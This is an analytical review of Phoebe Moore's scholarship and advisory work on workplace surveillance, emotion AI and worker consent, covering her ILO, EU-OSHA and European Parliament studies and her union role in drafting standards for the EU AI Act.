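Moore and Barnard (2025), in *Affective computing, algorithmic affect management, and the quantified worker*, write that only their own team and Frank Pasquale, an American law professor who also endorsed the 2024 report, had previously studied affective computing in relation to work and the tracking of workers. This overlooks two studies published in April 2023. Boyd and Andalibi published their analysis of patents, and Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence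 Use in the Workplace*, treated workers as data subjects, much as Moore does. Moore and her co-authors contributed a name for the link between reading emotions and managing people, along with survey evidence from workers who had experienced it.

### Digital rights from the left

In February 2026 Moore and two Essex colleagues, Peter Bloom and Rodrigo Nunes, published *Consent, coercion, colonialism* in the journal *Globalizations*. The article argues that life online has gone from real choice to superficial consent and is now moving towards coercion. For example, a torch app asks for the user's location, and a website has a bright button for accepting all tracking but hides the option to refuse behind several clicks. People who refuse may lose the service.

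The article still uses Gramsci's theory and concludes that coercion now outweighs consent on the major platforms. Moore had said much the same about South Korea's rulers twenty years earlier.

This is a change from her position in 2023, when she wrote that consumers have both choice and the capacity to consent, and workers have neither. If consumers cannot really consent either, the difference between them and workers is one of degree, which probably makes the argument stronger. Someone who refuses a cookie banner may be unable to read an article, while a worker who refuses a scanner may be unable to pay their rent.

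The article does not always distinguish between the two groups. It describes a British leisure company that turned away "users" who would not enrol in facial recognition, and cites the Information Commissioner's Office. This is probably the Serco case, which was about employees.

The word "colonialism" in the title likens companies that take data from daily life to empires that took land. The comparison works best for low-paid workers who moderate content in Kenya or label data in the Philippines, mostly for the benefit of companies in richer countries. It is less convincing for someone in London who clicks "accept all" on a website, because they have lost neither land nor self-government.

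In another example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 because of a false facial recognition match and held him for thirty hours. This was a serious injustice, but it has little to do with consent, since police do not normally need a suspect's permission to identify them.

The article closes with a manifesto of eight demands. Transactions would by default collect no personal data wherever that is possible. People could refuse data collection without losing essential services, and could see their data and withdraw it before anyone used it to profile them. They would have a right to be recognised correctly by algorithms and an equally strong right to anonymity. Governments would break up the largest technology companies and create public alternatives. The manifesto also calls for holding those who misuse data to account and for tying digital rights to the redistribution of wealth.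 Moore and colleagues also want to ban emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time facial recognition in public places.

The manifesto's bans are its most practical part, as the EU's rule on emotion recognition shows. Its broader demands need exceptions that it does not include. For example, an employee who withdrew her data before anyone processed it might not get paid. Correct recognition can require more data about a person, which conflicts with anonymity. The manifesto calls for a balance between the two but does not explain how to strike it. It also does not estimate the cost of making non-digital methods the default.

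There is no sign yet of a published reply. An early copy of the article shows 295 views and one citation.

Moore's fourth book as sole author, *Consent Machines*, will be about the same problem. The Oxford Internet Institute said in 2026 that she was still writing it, and it does not appear to have come out.

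## Advisory work for the ILO, European Union bodies and trade unions

Moore has also taken her arguments to organisations that make workplace rules. An early example is *The psychosocial impacts of technological change in contemporary workplaces* (Akhtar and Moore, 2016), an article in an ILO journal about stress in digital workplaces and how unions were responding. The ILO and EU bodies later commissioned work from her. She repeatedly recommends that workers' representatives have a say before an employer installs workplace software.

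### The ILO and Convention 190

The ILO's workers' bureau, ACTRAV, commissioned Moore to write *The threat of physical and psychosocial violence and harassment in digitalized work* (2018), a 40-page discussion paper for that June's International Labour Conference. Governments, employers and unions would begin negotiating a treaty on workplace violence and harassment at the conference. According to the Future of Work Hub, Moore warns businesses against creating new hierarchies that put profit before people. She later cited the paper for the argument that digital tracking encourages micro-management, which causes stress and anxiety.

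The conference adopted the treaty, Convention 190, in June 2019. The University of Essex calls Moore's paper "a foundational document in the deliberations". Only Essex makes this claim, and the ILO's preparatory documents are evidence against it.

The ILO's governing body discussed a treaty on violence at seven sessions before putting it on the conference agenda in 2015. In October 2016 a meeting of experts agreed that the ILO needed a new instrument and replaced "violence" with "violence and harassment" in the title. The ILO's *Ending violence and harassment against women and men* (2017), the background report for the conference, drew on a study of the law in 80 countries and proposed the key elements of a convention. Its bibliography lists nothing by Phoebe Moore, which proves little because her paper came out the following year. The treaty already had an outline by then.

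Digital harassment was also being discussed by then. The 2017 bibliography includes work on cyberbullying, and Moore later quoted an ILO text from that year on violence that occurs "via technology".

The finished convention covers harassment through work-related communications, including digital ones. In a message on eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on online commerce, the ILO describes it as the first global treaty to recognise this kind of violence. A manager's abusive texts would clearly fall under that clause, but a stressful productivity score might not, so the treaty does not fully address Moore's main concern. She briefed one side of the negotiations on a new subject, but "foundational" exaggerates her contribution.

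From 2022 Moore worked with Ekkehard Ernst of the ILO's research department. She helped him and a group on work in the digital economy set up an ILO observatory on AI.

### AI and safety at work

EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, published Moore's discussion paper on AI in May 2019, according to EUROGIP's *OSH, future of work and artificial intelligence* (2019). For *OSH and the Future of Work* (2019), Moore drew on published research and interviewed trade unionists and safety specialists, mostly in September and October 2018.

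One of Moore's examples of a benefit of AI comes from a chemicals company that makes optical parts. An inspector there used to sit still for hours, checking repeated images of tiny chips for faults. This strained the eyes and risked damage to muscles and joints. AI now does the whole task and so removes those dangers. Moore does not say what happened to the inspector, though elsewhere in the paper she counts job loss as a risk to workers' health.

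One risk arises in factories that fill small, customised orders. A worker uses a headset or tablet to follow instructions for a task they have never done before, then moves on to another unfamiliar task when the order is complete. The company needs skilled people only to write the instructions, so workers on the line never learn a trade. The device can also push them to work faster.

Moore's evidence for this second example is an expert's account, without injury rates or a comparison with older training methods. A headset could also help someone without qualifications get a factory job. The outcome probably depends on whether the company then teaches them anything, which fits Moore's conclusion that the risk comes from how employers introduce AI, not from the technology alone.

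EU-OSHA lists the paper among the sources for a later policy brief on digitalisation. The agency's *Artificial intelligence for worker management* cites a 2019 EU-OSHA publication and a 2020 European Parliament publication, both probably by Moore, for its definition of the subject. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the ILO documents, although an agency citing its own publications shows only modest influence.

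Essex also credits Moore with leading or co-leading a later EU-OSHA project on AI and robotics, but does not describe her part in it. The agency's work in that area includes *Cognitive automation*, a report on how automating mental tasks affects safety.

### Studies for the European Parliament and Commission

Moore's largest policy study was for the European Parliament. Its Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) commissioned her in 2019, after a proposal from Lina Gálvez Muñoz, a Spanish member of the panel. *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work* came out in December 2020.

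Mihalis Kritikos, the official in charge of the project, praises the study's "methodological rigour" in a post on a Parliament blog, *Workplace monitoring in the era of artificial intelligence* (Kritikos, 2020), so this is not an independent review. He also calls Moore "Professor", but the study lists her as an associate professor at Leicester.

The study covers monitoring technology, its effects on relations between staff and managers, and the development of data protection law. Moore compares ten countries, seven in the EU (Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden) and three outside it (Nigeria, Norway and the United Kingdom). She also briefly describes the working lives of nine people, including a content moderator, a financial analyst and a dentist.

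Moore concludes that content moderators and "AI trainers" are under the most surveillance and psychological strain. Nine accounts are too few to rank occupations, though they can show what that strain is like.

She also cites *Bărbulescu v Romania* as a case in which an employer broke privacy rules, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the Romanian state, because its courts had not properly protected an engineer whose employer read his private messages. The actual ruling helps Moore's argument because it makes governments, to which she addresses most of her proposals, responsible for protecting workers.

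Those proposals appear in a separate options brief from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2020). Suppose a supermarket wants to film its tills to prevent theft. Under Moore's scheme, the company's data protection officer and a trained union officer, with equal authority, would first negotiate over whether the cameras were necessary and proportionate. If the shop could prevent theft without constant filming, it would have to do that instead. The two sides could also decide against any tracking. If the cameras went ahead, they would choose the system together, assess its effect on privacy and keep checking it afterwards.

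The brief has four policy options:

- Employers would involve unions or other worker representatives at every stage.
- Every EU country would write co-determination into its labour law, giving workers seats on management boards and a part in decisions about working conditions. The brief lists eight member states without it, including Italy and Belgium.
- Businesses would draw up codes of conduct and certification with unions and employers' associations.
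- Unions and employers would govern workers' data collectively, and would rethink consent as something a union can negotiate.

This is a more practical answer to the problem of consent than asking each cashier to sign a form. But it works best where workers already have a strong union, and many of the most closely monitored workers do not. The second option is also politically difficult, because the EU's treaties require governments to agree unanimously to any EU law on co-determination.

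The Parliament published the study as background material for its members, not as a statement of its official position. The AI Act, which came into force in 2024, requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. This requirement is much weaker than the shared decision Moore had proposed, and there is no evidence that it came from her study.

According to the University of Essex, Moore also led or co-led a "Legal and Social Study of Algorithmic Management" for the European Commission's employment department. The university doesn't describe the study's method, findings or use in policy, so the study adds little evidence of her influence.

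### Standards for the AI Act

In 2025 Moore began representing the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in the drafting of technical standards for the AI Act, a role Essex dates to 2025–2026. The ETUC has 45 million members in 39 countries, and EU law gives it a recognised role in standard-setting, according to KAN's *The ETUC*, an interview with one of the confederation's leaders. Unions have reason to take part because large multinational companies have a great deal of influence in the bodies that write the standards.

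The AI Act classes software for ranking job applicants as high-risk. Article 17 requires a company that sells it to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. This means regulators start by assuming that the company has met the matching legal requirement. The company can use another method, but must show that it is good enough.

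The Commission first asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write a standard. Experts on their joint AI committee draft it, and the committee votes on the draft. After a public enquiry, the experts deal with the comments, and then national standards bodies hold a formal vote. The presumption starts only when the Commission cites the published standard in the EU's Official Journal.

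The ETUC nominates experts to the drafting groups, and task forces of trade unionists help these experts prepare comments, according to its *STAND Newsletter August 2025* (2025). The ETUC can argue for changes, but only the national bodies have a formal vote.

In a 2022 CEN-CENELEC newsletter, the ETUC had raised concerns about excessive surveillance, discrimination by biased algorithms and abuse of personal data. It accepted that technical guidance could help developers follow the law, but warned that standards alone could not guarantee workers' rights.

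In June 2025 its task force met to comment on draft standards on risk management and quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. It later proposed that a third standard include extra guidance on reducing bias. CEN-CENELEC's updates on this work do not name Moore, so her influence on the texts is unknown.

The standards are late. The Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" texts at a committee meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The table shows the latest reported progress on the three standards.

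| Standard | Purpose | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved on 12 July 2026 and published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Working draft circulated in March 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) was premature in declaring that "This standard changes everything", because the presumption of conformity depends on citation in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the standard as in force from 14 October 2026, but the software vendor Lumenova AI noted in a guide updated after the July vote that the Commission had not yet cited it.

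The standard is also for organisations that provide AI systems, so it gives less guidance on how an employer uses them. Even if the maker of the applicant-ranking software followed every procedure, an employer could still use the product in a way its staff oppose.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and staff monitoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the experts time to finish, but workers will wait longer for enforceable protection. The ban on emotion recognition at work already applies.

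The ETUC set out a further objection in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*. The amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into separate machinery law. The article's example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person. The manufacturer can follow the AI Act standards in the meantime, but those standards cannot create a protection that the law does not contain.

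### The Essex observatory and the case against the AI Act

Moore's Essex observatory compares AI policy in Brazil, Canada, China, India, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. According to the University of Essex's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work*, researchers sort material on each under three headings: "regulation" for laws, "development" for what companies do, and "governance" for civil society, including unions. The observatory also tracks policy documents. The common headings make the countries easier to compare, but researchers still have to judge the balance between business and workers in each one.

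Moore applied this method to the EU with two Essex colleagues, the legal scholar Carlo Petrucci and James Muldoon of the business school. In *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work* (Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon, 2025), they argue that the AI Act favours companies over workers because it treats the spread of AI as inevitable. The Act regulates how employers use the technology but gives workers no right to refuse it. The commentary appeared in *Global Political Economy*, which Moore co-edited.

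Some of their evidence is weak. They point out that ChatGPT's release in 2022 disrupted the law's drafting, whereas strikes and recessions did not. But ChatGPT was the kind of product the law was meant to regulate, and it did not fit a draft written for systems with one intended purpose, so lawmakers would have had to respond even if a university had released it.

They also criticise the April 2024 corrigendum, a late round of corrections, for adding phrases about innovation and the "uptake" of AI. Much of this language was already in the text Parliament adopted in March. One passage they quote also promises a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

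Later events support them better. The article mentions an open letter from 46 large companies asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The 2026 amendment partly met that request, with delays of sixteen months for some systems and a year for others. The standards were also not ready, so corporate pressure was not the only reason for the delays.

The Act already protects workers by banning most emotion recognition at work and classing software for hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring as high-risk. Official guidelines interpret "workers" broadly enough to include trainees, volunteers and job applicants. Moore and colleagues acknowledge much of this and call the Act probably the strongest law of its kind in the world.

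They also write that there is little evidence that AI benefits workers in the long term. This is hard to reconcile with the chip inspection described in Moore's own EU-OSHA paper, at least for the workers who would otherwise do the inspecting.

They overstate the Act's requirements when they write that high-risk systems must be tested in a "sandbox", a controlled trial under a regulator's supervision. The Act requires governments to set up sandboxes but does not require companies to use them. For most workplace systems, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment without an outside body. Self-assessment would have been a better example of the Act's reliance on business than the wording of the corrigendum.

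Their strongest point is that telling workers about a system does not let them refuse it. Defenders of the Act can reply that it mainly regulates products, and that Article 2(11) lets national laws and collective agreements give workers more protection, as German labour law already does. In a country with weak unions and no such law, workers might get no protection beyond being told about the system.
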